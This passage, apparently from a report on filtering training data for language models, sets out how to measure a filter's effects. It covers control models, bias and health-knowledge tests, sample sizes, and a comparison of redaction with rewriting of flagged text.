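A developer can measure a filter's effects directly by training several small models that differ only in their data. One would use the original corpus, another the filtered corpus, and a third a corpus with as much text deleted at random as the filter removed. The third model would show how much of any change comes from having less text. Each model should see the remaining documents in the same order as far as possible. Repeating the training with different random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance.

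To test for religious bias, the developer could ask each model about people who are identical except for their religion, and compare the answers. The questions should cover small religions as well as large ones, since a filter may remove a larger share of the corpus's text about small religions.

Tests of health knowledge should include practical questions about living with an illness, because a model trained without most of the accounts written by patients could still do well on questions from a medical textbook. Small drops in accuracy are hard to detect. If two models score around 60 per cent on separate sets of questions, each set needs about 18,000 questions before a difference of one percentage point exceeds the margin of error. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number.

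The developer should also compare ways of handling the flagged text, such as redacting names and rewriting, which had very different effects on what models learned about the invented companies. The same comparison on patients' posts would show whether rewriting keeps what patients wrote about treatment and side effects, and whether the model can still connect an illness to the person who described it.
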